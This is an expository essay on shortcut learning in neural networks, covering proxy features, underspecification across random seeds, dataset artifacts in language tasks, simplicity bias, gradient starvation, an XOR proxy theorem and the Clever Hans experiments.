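Suppose the pictures come from a source where every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A rule based on grass and a rule based on the animal then give the same answer on every picture, whether there are a thousand or a million. Testing on new pictures from that source can't distinguish the two rules either.

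Such cases are also hard to rule out. If a fraction p of the pictures are counterexamples, in which the background points to the wrong label, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 pictures is (1 - p)^1000. This drops to 5% when p is about 0.003, so finding no counterexamples in 1,000 pictures shows, with 95% confidence, only that their rate is below about 0.3%. The bound applies only to the source of those pictures. The rate could be much higher elsewhere, such as on a farm by the sea, where a third of the cows might be standing on sand.

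D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, connect this problem to a "lack of positivity", a term from causal inference for data in which some relevant combination of circumstances never occurs. One of their examples is a simple model of an epidemic. The model has a transmission rate β and an average infectious period D. Early on, almost everyone is still susceptible, and the number of infected people I follows

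dI/dt = (β - 1/D) × I

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β - 1/D. This growth rate is 0.3 per day if β is 0.5 per day and D is 5 days, and also if β is 0.4 per day and D is 10 days. But under the model's full equations, about 23% of the population is infected at once at the peak in the first case and about 40% in the second. In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, two settings that fitted the early data identically led to peaks orders of magnitude apart. The setting that gradient descent found depended on its starting value of D. Telling such settings apart takes data from later in the epidemic or outside knowledge, such as how long patients stay infectious, rather than more careful counts of early cases.

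Data from another source can supply the missing cases, but it can also introduce a new proxy. Suppose pneumonia appears in 10% of one hospital's scans and 50% of another's. Every scan carries a mark that identifies its hospital, so the mark predicts nothing within either hospital. In the pooled scans, however, it predicts pneumonia. *When More is Less* (2023) finds that equalising the disease rates in the two hospitals' data often but not always improves accuracy for the group on which a network performs worst.

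### Cases that are rare

If 5 of 1,000 training pictures are counterexamples, a rule that uses only the background gets those five wrong, while the rule "follow the background, except in these five pictures" fits all 1,000. A large enough network can learn the second rule by memorising the exceptions, which often changes its weights less than giving up the proxy would.

On new pictures from the same source, the rule with memorised exceptions scores about 99.5%, while a perfect animal rule scores 100%. Despite this high score, a network using the rule with memorised exceptions gets every new cow on sand wrong.

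Nagarajan and colleagues show that a classifier can rely on a proxy feature even when the training data contain counterexamples. They split handwritten digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, and gave a linear classifier enough features to separate the classes perfectly without using colour. They then added an input representing background colour. In training, the colour agreed with the label in 50% to 100% of examples, so every training set below 100% contained counterexamples. In the shifted test, the colour always disagreed with the label. The more often the colour agreed in training, the lower the test accuracy was.

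### Two tasks with the same training data

When the revealing cases are missing altogether, one might still hope for a cleverer training procedure that works out what people meant. A short argument rules this out, at least in general:

1. A training procedure builds its rule from the labelled examples and its own design, sometimes with the help of random numbers.
2. One client wants a cow detector, and another wants a pasture detector. In the pictures they have, every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. Both clients therefore supply the same pictures with the same labels.
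3. The procedure gives both clients the same rule, or the same odds of each rule if it uses random numbers.
4. For a cow on sand, the first client needs the answer +1 and the second needs -1. A rule can give only one of them.
5. So no procedure that sees only the data can succeed at both tasks.

On pictures where the animal and background conflict, the rule's accuracies for the two clients always add up to 100%. Geirhos and colleagues show the same problem with stars and moons, and conclude that data can't replace assumptions.

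The argument is valid, but it doesn't show that a procedure must fail at the task people care about. If nearly everyone wants cow detectors rather than pasture detectors, a procedure that favours animals over backgrounds will nearly always be right. An inductive bias could in principle supply what the data lack, but whether the biases of real networks do so is an empirical question.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tested this by training 270 small Transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to sort strings of parentheses into two classes. Two rules fit the million training strings perfectly. The first requires a string to have as many opening as closing parentheses. The second also requires each closing parenthesis to come after the opening one it matches. The team kept every string that satisfies only the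 first rule, such as ")(", out of training.

Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on test data from the same source as its training data. On 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, most networks fell into two clusters, one following the counting rule and the other the nesting rule. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on their settings and random seed. Weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, pushed two-layer networks towards nesting but one-layer and three-layer networks towards counting.

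So these networks had inductive biases, some of them strong, but the biases followed from design choices with no obvious connection to what a person might intend. Someone who wanted the nesting rule would have done best with two layers, but could not have learned this from the training data or the same-source scores.

On the new strings, a few one-layer networks answered according to the first symbol alone. That rule gets half of the negative training examples wrong, so the networks must have used something better on familiar strings. The team suspects that the first-symbol rule was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on strings like those in the training set. Patterns in a network's internal attention to ordinary strings helped to predict which rule it would follow on the new ones, so looking inside a network can reveal differences that don't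 show up in its test score.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Sometimes a rule that uses the proxy fits the data better than any rule that doesn't. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the surgical ink doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect things the doctor knows that the rest of the image doesn't show, so the most accurate rule on such data has to use it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and would expect it to affect identically trained networks in the same way.

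They contrast it with underspecification, in which a training set-up can return many different rules that score equally well on a same-source test. To look for it, they trained the same network many times and changed little more than the random seed, a number that determines things such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. They used two image networks: ResNet-50, a standard design, and BiT, a larger one that had already trained on another big image collection. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets:

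| Test images | 50 runs of ResNet-50 | 30 runs of BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, same source | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Strongly altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Objects in varied settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The spread among the ResNet-50 runs was about twenty times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary photographs. A run's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of how well it would handle corrupted ones.

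All 50 ResNet-50 runs did badly on pixelated images, and the drop in accuracy from 75.9% to 19.7% is far larger than the differences between runs. The seed affects which run does slightly less badly, but it can't explain a weakness they all share, which must come from the data or from biases common to every run. The image tests also don't identify the features behind the differences between runs.

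The language experiments are more informative about proxies. The team trained five copies of BERT, a language network, on the same text with different seeds, then trained each copy 20 separate times to rate how similar two sentences are. A network that relies on gender stereotypes will rate "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" than to "a woman is walking". The correlation between such gaps and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 networks, while their scores on the ordinary test stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. Higher scores went with only slightly stronger reliance on gender, if at all, so this proxy, unlike the ink marks, wasn't needed for accuracy.

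They found the same pattern in natural language inference, where a network reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All 100 networks scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. In the training data, the first sentence tends to imply the second when the two share many words, but that link doesn't hold in a shifted test called HANS. A network's rank on the standard test was almost uncorrelated with its rank on HANS (0.07).

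Underspecification also occurs in linear models. Many genetic variants are so strongly correlated that researchers pick one from each cluster to represent the rest. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from different selections of these variants. The models performed about equally well on British participants in a large health database, but their performance varied much more on participants the study classed as "non-British". A variant that is strongly correlated with the causal one in one population can be a poor substitute for it in another.

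Small random differences between training runs can greatly change how well a model performs on unfamiliar data. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of recorded speech, using different random seeds. Every run started from identical weights, so the seed affected mainly the order of the examples and the random switching-off of units during training (dropout). The share of words the runs got wrong differed by 0.04 percentage points on held-out speech from the same collection. On Common Voice, a different collection, it differed by 8.57 points, and the run that had done best on the first collection did worst.

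Ginjala and colleagues also found that more data didn't steadily reduce the problem. When they increased the training data from 100 to 460 hours of similar, clean recordings, runs differed more in how unequally they treated ethnic groups. A larger and more varied set of 960 hours reduced the effect of the seed on most measures but didn't remove it. Variety may supply missing cases that volume alone doesn't, but the team couldn't separate the two effects with only six seeds. They didn't identify a proxy feature, so the experiment is evidence of underspecification but not of any particular shortcut.

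One response is to train many networks from different random seeds and keep the one that does best on a shifted test, but that network may not do as well on another test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares networks by how often one can prove that no tiny change to an input will alter the answer. For handwritten digits, the correlations between results on two test sets were at least 96.6%, but for images of frost on Mars, the correlation was as low as 31.1%.

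### When every word is suspect

Proxy features are harder to identify in language than in photographs. A cow is often clearly distinct from the grass around it, but the words that act as proxies in a text also carry its meaning. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that any correlation between a single word and the label in a language-understanding task is spurious. "Amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "not" or be sarcastic. The paper defines a competency problem as one in which no single feature x_i carries information about the label on its own. With two labels, this means p(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every feature.

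They then show why data that people collect will almost never look like this. Imagine someone drawing reviews from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever a negative review contains "amazing", the collector rejects it with probability r and draws again. Among reviews with that word, all the positive ones survive but only a fraction 1 - r of the negative ones, so the share of positives becomes

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × (1 - r)) = 1 / (2 - r)

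The share is 52.6% when r is 0.1 and 66.7% when r is 0.5. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome resembles the effect of many human biases, not that people literally work this way.

The size of the data set doesn't appear in the formula. More data from the same biased process leaves the share at 52.6% and just makes it more certain. One can see this in the test statistic they use, which for two labels is

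z = 2 × √n × (observed share - 0.5)

where n is the number of times the word occurs. A share of 52.6% gives a z of about 0.5 after 100 occurrences, which looks like noise, and about 5.3 after 10,000, which is very unlikely to be chance even among 28,000 words. Larger data sets therefore wash out chance correlations but turn small biases into reliable signals that a network can use.

Gardner and colleagues applied a three-label version of this test to SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs for natural language inference, and found many biased words, including ordinary ones such as "for" and "near". To see whether networks use these biases, they gave a trained network single words as input. The network's probability for a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words strongly associated with that label than for weakly associated words. On a data set about a hundredth of the size, the gap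 was only 2 points, although that experiment also used a different network. The effect could be different in full sentences, because a single word is a very unusual input, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that every SNLI example containing "nobody is" has the label "contradiction". This is probably because the easiest way to contradict a sentence about a boy in a pool is to write "Nobody is in a pool". A network can exploit such patterns without reading the first sentence. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) cites 57.7% accuracy for networks that see only the second sentence, compared with about 33% for guessing.

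The test isn't very informative without a strict threshold. *ToMATO* (2025) applies it to four benchmarks used to test language models on people's mental states, and flags between 1.16% and 6.04% of the vocabulary. But it flags any word with a z-score above 1.96 or below -1.96, and about 5% of unbiased words would meet that threshold by chance.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that words correlate with labels even when nobody is biased. Suppose 10% of all food reviews use a negation, as in "isn't delicious". Then "delicious" will appear mostly in positive reviews, because people negate less often than they affirm. It would carry no information only if reviewers negated exactly half the time. Since almost every word correlates with some label, correlation alone can't show which words are harmful for a model to rely on. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both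 "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually leaves the sentiment unchanged, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. The counts for the two words could be identical, so seeing this difference requires some knowledge of language and food. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly distinguishes words that are irrelevant to the label from words that the label depends on, such as negations.

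Eisenstein's objection seems right as a matter of definition. "Amazing" is a legitimate clue, and a network goes wrong only when the word overrides its context. The sampling argument still holds because it doesn't depend on calling every correlation spurious.

Balancing every word across the labels still wouldn't determine which rule a network learns. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four phrases: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A network can still memorise the four pairs, and it may then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". One could also balance pairs of words, then triples, and so on, but once every combination appears equally often with every label, the text no longer predicts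 the label and the network has nothing to learn.

A preference for simple rules may not help here, and could do harm. Gardner and colleagues point out that many measures of simplicity favour rules with low sensitivity, meaning that few changes to a single input alter the answer. Language often has high sensitivity, since adding "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Pairs of training examples that differ in one input and have different labels could correct the preference, but random samples contain few such pairs when there are many inputs. Among 100 random cases, the expected number of pairs that differ in exactly one input is about 48 with ten yes-or-no inputs and about 0.0001 with 30.

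## Why easily learned features are learned first and crowd out others

A network may learn one feature long before another that predicts the label equally well. The order matters because each training step depends on what the network still gets wrong, so a feature learned early changes how much the network learns about the others.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature. Predictivity is the share of examples in which the feature alone gives the right label. Availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. A feature is more available when it is amplified, for example when it takes up more of the picture, and less available when recovering it takes several layers of nonlinear processing.

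Amplification alone can determine which feature a network learns first. In a new version of the cow and camel data, shape agrees with the label in 95% of pictures and background in only 90%, but shape is recorded as +1 or -1 and background as +10 or -10. With both weights starting at zero and a learning rate of 0.01, the first step sets the shape weight to 0.0045 and the background weight to 0.04. The background weight multiplies an input of size 10, so background contributes 0.40 to the score and shape only 0.0045. Background's larger scale increases both its weight's gradient and that weight's effect on the score by a factor of ten.

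For roughly 1,700 steps, this network classifies every picture by its background, although shape is the better predictor. Shape's contribution then overtakes the background's, and with enough further training the two settle near 2.94 and 2.20, the same values they would have reached without the amplification. So in a linear network trained to convergence on data like these, availability affects the order in which features are learned but not the final rule.

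Hermann and colleagues also found that linear networks were relatively unbiased but nonlinear ones were not. They generated data from two hidden quantities, a core feature and a shortcut, each spread over the same 100 inputs. The core feature always had a predictivity of 0.9. The statistically best classifier for the same data may also use the shortcut somewhat, so their measure, shortcut bias, counts only how much more a trained network relies on the shortcut than that classifier does.

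When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on that feature even when it was less predictive. When the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and was 64 times as strong in the input as the core feature, adding layers increased the bias toward the shortcut. In a separate comparison with equally predictive features, networks with nonlinear hidden units were more biased than otherwise identical linear ones.

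The same thing happened with images when the team trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours each predicted the label. The network relied too heavily on the colour of whichever shape covered more pixels, even when that colour was less predictive. This may help explain why backgrounds so often become proxies, since a background usually covers more of a photograph than the animal does.

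### Simplicity bias

A feature's size and the boundary it requires both affect how easily it is learned. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) define a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that classifies as accurately as the feature allows. The simplest features need a single threshold. In their 5-slab feature, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands along a line, and separating them takes four pieces.

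Their synthetic data had one threshold feature and 49 five-band features, each of which predicted every label on its own. The trained networks used only the threshold feature. The team tested this by shuffling the values of some features among the examples, which breaks their link with the label. Shuffling all 49 five-band features changed neither the networks' answers nor their confidence, while shuffling the threshold feature reduced their accuracy to chance. Networks trained without the threshold feature reached 100% accuracy, which shows that they could learn the five-band features.

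The first gradient step suggests why networks learn a threshold feature before a three-band feature, in which one label occupies the middle band and the other label the two outer bands. When the bands are symmetric, the average product of the three-band feature and the label is zero, so the first step does not move a simple weighted sum toward using the feature. A network has to combine several hidden units to pick out the middle band. A threshold feature produces a large gradient from the start.

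Networks can favour a simpler feature even when this makes them less accurate on data like their training data. In another experiment, the threshold feature predicted 95% of labels and the banded features, now with seven bands, predicted all of them. The networks scored about 95% on test data from the same source, and shuffling the threshold feature again reduced their accuracy to 50%. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had fitted most of the training examples that the threshold feature mispredicted without learning any of the 49 banded features that would have predicted them correctly.

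Shah and colleagues also placed a handwritten 0 above every picture of a car and a handwritten 1 above every picture of a truck. Four standard image networks trained on these combined images used the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. Shah and colleagues designed these experiments to be extreme cases, and they only conjecture that the same bias explains failures on natural data.

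### How one feature starves another

A feature learned early also weakens the training signal for those learned later. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) called this effect gradient starvation and found that frequent features within a class slow the learning of rarer ones.

Easily learned features crowd out others because each example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to r, the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. Once grass gives a picture a margin of 5, r has fallen from 0.5 to 0.0067. That picture then contributes only about 1/75 as much to learning shape as it did at the start, even if the network has learned nothing about shape.

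Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) show in *Gradient Starvation* that a small change in the data can make an easily learned feature crowd out another. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When no straight line could separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line just fitted between the crescents. The network now used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, which left its boundary very close to some of the points. Longer training didn't restore the curve, and neither did weight decay, dropout or a different optimiser.

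"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second. For two features that overlap slightly in the training examples, the paper proves that the stronger one starves the weaker one in a very wide network, whose output is approximately a linear function of its weights. It also notes that starvation can be useful if the dominant feature stays reliable, because it can prevent the network from picking up weaker features that would only lead to overfitting.

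However, learning grass weakens the training signal for shape only on pictures where grass gives the right answer. A cow on sand has a negative margin, so its r stays high and it keeps pushing the network towards shape. Whether the network ends up relying on the proxy then depends on how many such counterexamples are in the training data.

### A proxy against an XOR signal

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow this competition from the first step to the last. Each example is a list of d inputs, all +1 or -1. The label depends on the first two:

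y = -x_1 × x_2

The label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and -1 if they match (exclusive or, or XOR). Neither input alone predicts the label. The third input, x_3, is the proxy, and it matches the label in a fraction 1 - λ of the examples. The remaining fraction λ are counterexamples, so a smaller λ means a stronger proxy. All other inputs are noise.

The network has one layer of hidden units, each with incoming weights w and an outgoing weight a, and both sets of weights train together. Every step uses a fresh batch of examples, so memorisation cannot explain any of the results below.

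Each unit's outgoing weight starts at +θ or -θ. Its incoming weights start as a random vector of length θ spread over d inputs, so a typical incoming weight is about θ/√d. The weight on the proxy and the component of w that helps to detect XOR (the signal) therefore start at about the same small size, but the first training steps change them by different amounts.

The push on the proxy weight is the average of r × y × a × x_3 over the examples that switch the unit on. About half of all examples switch it on, and x_3 agrees with y in most of these. With the loss that LaBonte and Muthukumar use, which is twice the usual logistic loss, the push is about (1/2 - λ) × θ and doesn't shrink as the number of inputs grows.

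The push on the signal mostly cancels. For a unit with a positive outgoing weight, the useful direction is (+1, -1) in the first two inputs. Examples with those values push the unit that way, but examples with (-1, +1), which have the same label, push it the opposite way. The two pushes differ only if the unit is on for more examples of one kind than the other. Early in training, the first two inputs affect whether the unit is on only if its other terms sum to nearly zero. This is true of about 11% of examples when d is 100 and about 1% when d is 10,000. This share and the net push both shrink in proportion to 1/√d, which gives the proxy a head start of about a factor of √d.

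Training then goes through three phases.

In the first few steps, the proxy weight of every unit takes the same sign as its outgoing weight, a. The push on the proxy weight always has the sign of a, and a proxy weight that starts with the opposite sign is small enough to cross zero soon. With 100 inputs, a learning rate of 0.05 and λ = 0.1, this typically takes about five steps. From then on, every unit's response to x_3 moves the score towards the label that x_3 indicates.

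Next, the proxy grows exponentially, because its weight and the outgoing weight speed up each other's growth. In the example above, the proxy weight doubles about every 35 steps. The signal also grows exponentially, and nothing suppresses it yet, but its updates are so much smaller that it stays far behind. By the end of this phase, the network's answer is x_3 for nearly every input.

The last phase takes up most of the training. Let γ be the average size of the margin. It is about +γ on ordinary examples and -γ on counterexamples, because the network follows x_3 on both. At each step the proxy weight changes by about

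learning rate × proxy weight × (1 - λ - 1/(1 + exp(-γ)))

The proxy's growth slows as the margin γ rises. The signal's growth slows far more, because its upper bound contains the factor exp(-γ), which is 0.018 at a margin of 4. This is gradient starvation again, derived for a nonlinear network in full training. The network no longer learns much from ordinary examples, and there are too few counterexamples to make up for this.

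The theorem covers networks trained for about log(d)/(learning rate) steps, which would be enough to learn XOR if the proxy were absent. Their accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on counterexamples, with probability approaching 1 as d grows.

The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log(d), so the share of counterexamples must shrink toward zero as the number of inputs, d, grows. It can shrink slowly, since 1/log(d) is 0.22 for a hundred inputs and still 0.07 for a million. The total number of counterexamples can even increase, because the batches must grow faster than d. If the share is 1/log(d)², for instance, the network trains on more counterexamples as d grows but still gets nearly all of them wrong. In this theorem, the outcome depends on their share of the gradient, so collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't help.

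The result applies only to networks with one hidden layer, inputs of +1 and -1, and a single proxy competing with a single signal. The condition on λ is needed only in the last phase. The proxy leads early on even when counterexamples are fairly common.

### When counterexamples stay common

If λ stays fixed, the proxy weight can't grow indefinitely. The formula above reaches zero when γ = log((1 - λ)/λ), which is 2.2 for λ = 0.1. At that margin, r is 0.1 on ordinary examples and 0.9 on counterexamples. Ordinary examples make up 90% of the data, so their total push on the weight is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and counterexamples push in the opposite direction with 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

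These forces cancel for the proxy, because ordinary examples strengthen it and counterexamples weaken it. They add up for the signal, because XOR gives the right label in both groups. LaBonte and Muthukumar use this in an idealised model of one hidden unit. The combined force of 0.18, multiplied by the square of the outgoing weight (2.2 in this model), gives the rate at which the signal grows:

R = 2 × λ × (1 - λ) × log((1 - λ)/λ)

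The table assumes that the proxy has already reached its resting size, the signal starts at 0.001, and the learning rate is 0.05.

| Share of counterexamples (λ) | Margin at which the proxy stops growing | Signal growth rate R | Steps until the signal overtakes the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.09 | about 1,690 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.40 | about 370 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.36 | about 380 |

In this model, the network always comes to rely on the signal instead of the proxy eventually, but having a tenth as many counterexamples can make this take more than four times as long. If training stopped at step 1,000, the network would have learned the signal with 10% counterexamples but would still rely on the proxy with 1%.

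The full simulations partly match this account. For large enough λ, the proxy weights rise and then fall, and several units learn the signal around step 500. The network then classifies both groups correctly, although some units keep their proxy weights. But in the run that LaBonte and Muthukumar use to illustrate the phases, with 100 inputs and λ = 0.1, the signal remains suppressed.

The idealised model probably overstates the signal, because it treats an upper limit on the signal's growth as the actual growth and ignores the growing signal's effect on the margins. There is no complete proof yet for a whole network with fixed λ. The formula also isn't a reliable way to choose an ideal number of counterexamples. R peaks near λ = 0.18 and falls to zero at 0.5, where x_3 is pure noise, but only because the model ties each outgoing weight to the size of the proxy weight, even though networks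 learn XOR without any proxy.

### Separate units for proxy and signal

In the simulations with fixed λ, some units learn the signal and others keep the proxy. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) had already found this division in experiments with harder features. In one pair, both features were parities, which extend XOR to more inputs by multiplying them together. The intended feature was the product of ten inputs and always matched the label. The proxy was the product of four other inputs and matched the label in 90% of examples.

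One experiment tracked the weights of a network with 100 hidden units as it trained on a continuous supply of fresh examples. Some units soon concentrated their weight on the four proxy inputs, and almost all of them continued to do so. Other units did not focus on the proxy early on and gradually developed larger weights on the ten intended inputs. The network ended up with two largely separate subnetworks that both contributed to the final score.

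The proxy subnetwork remained after the network had learned the intended feature well. When the proxy agreed with the label very often, even the outgoing weights from its units hardly changed. This explains why retraining only the last layer on balanced data can reduce reliance on a proxy. Retraining can reduce the proxy units' contribution while keeping that of the units for the intended feature.

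Qiu and colleagues also measured how much a proxy delays learning of the intended feature. Simpler proxies generally caused longer delays, but even a proxy nearly as complex as the intended feature slowed learning. Making the proxy more reliable had little effect up to a point, then sharply increased the delay. When counterexamples made up 1% of the data, the network still eventually learned the intended feature perfectly. This is consistent with the XOR theorem, which applies when the amount of training is fixed and counterexamples become ever rarer. With a limited data set, however, slower learning also led to worse final performance.

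Networks don't always learn the proxy first and the signal later. When Qiu and colleagues ran the same test with staircase functions, which build up in stages so that learning one part helps with the next, the network learned parts of both features at the same time. A remedy that stops training early and treats every mistake as a counterexample to the proxy could therefore select the wrong examples.

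### What the kernel analyses add

A very wide network allows a different kind of calculation. Its weights barely move during training, so one fixed function, the neural tangent kernel, describes how a training step on one example changes the score on another. The kernel has characteristic patterns of scores over the data, called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue κ that sets its learning speed. With a squared-error loss, the error along each pattern shrinks as

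exp(-learning rate × κ × time)

If one pattern has κ = 10 and another has κ = 1, then when the error along the first has fallen to 1% of its starting value, the error along the second is still at 63%.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study data with large clusters in which proxy and label agree, and small clusters of counterexamples. For linear networks, they prove that directions pointing towards larger clusters have larger eigenvalues if the clusters are otherwise comparable. The network learns faster along directions with larger eigenvalues, so it learns the proxy sooner.

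They also derive how much each direction contributes to the final score. Suppose that the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other, all at distance 1 from zero. A cluster with a share π of the data then gets a weight of

π / (σ² + π)

where σ² is the average variance within the clusters. Take two ordinary clusters with 47.5% of the data each and two counterexample clusters with 2.5% each. If σ² is 0.1, the weights are 0.83 and 0.20. If it is 0.001, they are nearly equal, at 1.00 and 0.96. So the proxy keeps its advantage after training only if examples within a cluster vary enough. This part of the analysis isn't about speed at all, since it describes the best possible linear fit to the data.

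Lim and colleagues find a bias in linear networks, whereas Hermann and colleagues prove, also with a kernel, that linear networks have none. The two groups addressed different questions. Hermann and colleagues changed the strength of features and assumed very little variation around each centre. Lim and colleagues changed the number of examples in each cluster, and they argue that real data vary too much for Hermann and colleagues' assumption to hold.

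Hermann and colleagues derive a condition under which networks with nonlinear hidden units give too much weight to the more available of two features. This happens when that feature also has the larger product of availability and μ, a number that rises with predictivity (μ is 1.28 for a predictivity of 0.9 and 1.04 for 0.85). For example, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time gets too much weight relative to a core feature that is right 90% of the time once the shortcut is about 1.24 times as available. This threshold depends on several approximations. The effect appears only in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the calculation indicates the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

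### Is "simple" just a name for whatever networks learn?

If researchers call a feature simple because a network learned it first, its simplicity can't explain why the network learned it first. Geirhos and colleagues asked what makes a solution easy to learn. They compared learning to speech, where the effort of saying a word depends on the speaker's anatomy and experience as well as on the word's length. Ease of learning similarly depends on a network's training data and on its architecture, as with location in the stars and moons task.

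The controlled experiments mostly avoid this criticism. Shah and colleagues fixed the number of straight pieces before training, Hermann and colleagues fixed the amplification, and LaBonte and Muthukumar compare a single input with a product of two. Qiu and colleagues judge a feature's complexity by how long a network takes to learn it. One can measure this time for each feature separately, then predict which will dominate when both are present. The explanation isn't circular because that prediction could be wrong.

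These measures don't give a single definition, however. Of a parity and a staircase function of the same degree, one can be much harder to learn than the other, and nobody knows how to count the straight pieces needed to recognise a cow. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier studies relied on partly artificial data because they lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature. The paper supplies one, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

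The criticism has more force for natural images. Lim and colleagues report that shortcut labels in photographs of birds and faces are more available to a ResNet-18 than the true labels. But they chose the shortcut labels by hand after inspecting the trained network's predictions, so it isn't very surprising that a network learns them easily. Their test with handwritten digits is stronger, because they set the size of a corner patch in advance and found that larger patches were more available.

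Hermann and colleagues also began by inferring availability from behaviour. Their networks relied on the background of bird photographs more than its predictivity justified, so they concluded that the background was more available than the bird. They then tested this conclusion by enlarging the bird, removing patches of background, or removing the background's colour. These changes improved accuracy on pictures where bird and background pointed to different labels. This is good evidence that backgrounds are highly available to these networks, but it doesn't provide a way to rank arbitrary features by availability before training.

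### Where learning speed and margins lead to different predictions

The explanation so far, the learning-speed account, is that a network relies on a proxy because it learns the proxy quickly. Another explanation starts from the fact that the logistic loss keeps falling as margins grow, even when every answer is already right. This max-margin account holds that networks rely on proxies because continued training moves them towards the rule whose smallest margin is largest for a given size of weights. It often predicts reliance on the same features as the learning-speed account, because a strongly amplified feature is quick to learn and also produces a large margin with small weights. The two accounts' predictions differ in three situations.

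A network can rely on a simple feature even when that feature has a small margin. In one of the data sets that Shah and colleagues analysed, a threshold feature and a three-band feature each predict every label. A network that maximised its margin would use both. They prove that a network with one hidden layer learns only the threshold feature, even when that feature separates the labels by a much smaller gap than the banded one does. The proof covers only a short period of training, so it doesn't refute the claim that training eventually maximises the margin, but it shows that a network can reach nearly perfect test accuracy long before it approaches that limit.

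The margin and learning-speed accounts also differ on whether the share of counterexamples matters. When examples are unlimited, the largest-margin rule depends on which inputs can occur, not how often. In the XOR task, every combination can occur if λ is above zero, and the largest-margin rule uses only the signal. On the margin account, the network should therefore eventually rely on the signal instead of the proxy, whether counterexamples make up 10% of the data or 0.01%. On the learning-speed account, their share determines which feature the network relies on, and the XOR theorem supports this account for training of realistic length.

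Finally, penalising large scores removes the incentive to keep increasing the margin. If that incentive were the only reason the network favours the proxy, a strong enough penalty should stop it from doing so. Lim and colleagues prove that a linear network trained with this penalty approaches the same balance of features as one trained with squared error, and that balance still favours the larger clusters. A small nonlinear network behaved the same way in their two-dimensional tests. However, Pezeshki and colleagues recovered the curved boundary between the crescents with such a penalty, so the incentive to increase margins does seem to be part of the cause in some tasks.

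## Tests of which features trained networks use in images and medicine

In the previous section's experiments, researchers knew which features were competing because they had built them into the data. Nobody has a list of the competing features in ordinary photographs or hospital scans, so finding out which ones a trained network uses takes a different kind of experiment. In 1907, while studying a horse, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked out the basic design.

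The horse Clever Hans answered questions by tapping his hoof, and seemed able to add, divide, read and keep track of the calendar. In 1904, a commission of 13 people, including a circus manager and several schoolteachers, found no trickery. Pfungst then tested Hans without spectators and with questioners other than his owner. He also varied whether Hans could see the questioner, using blinders, and whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans could answer strangers correctly, which ruled out fraud by the owner. But Hans got 50 of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner and only 2 of 35 when he couldn't. Questioners tensed up as the taps approached the right number and relaxed at the last one, which gave Hans a cue to stop.

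The test with blinders leaves some doubt on its own, because a horse that suddenly can't see might be too unsettled to do sums. But Hans also failed when he could clearly see a questioner who didn't know the answer, and blinders can't explain that. Some critics still point out that Pfungst never faked the cues to make Hans tap a particular wrong number. Pfungst only removed the cue, while tests of neural networks remove cues and also put them in conflict with the right answer.

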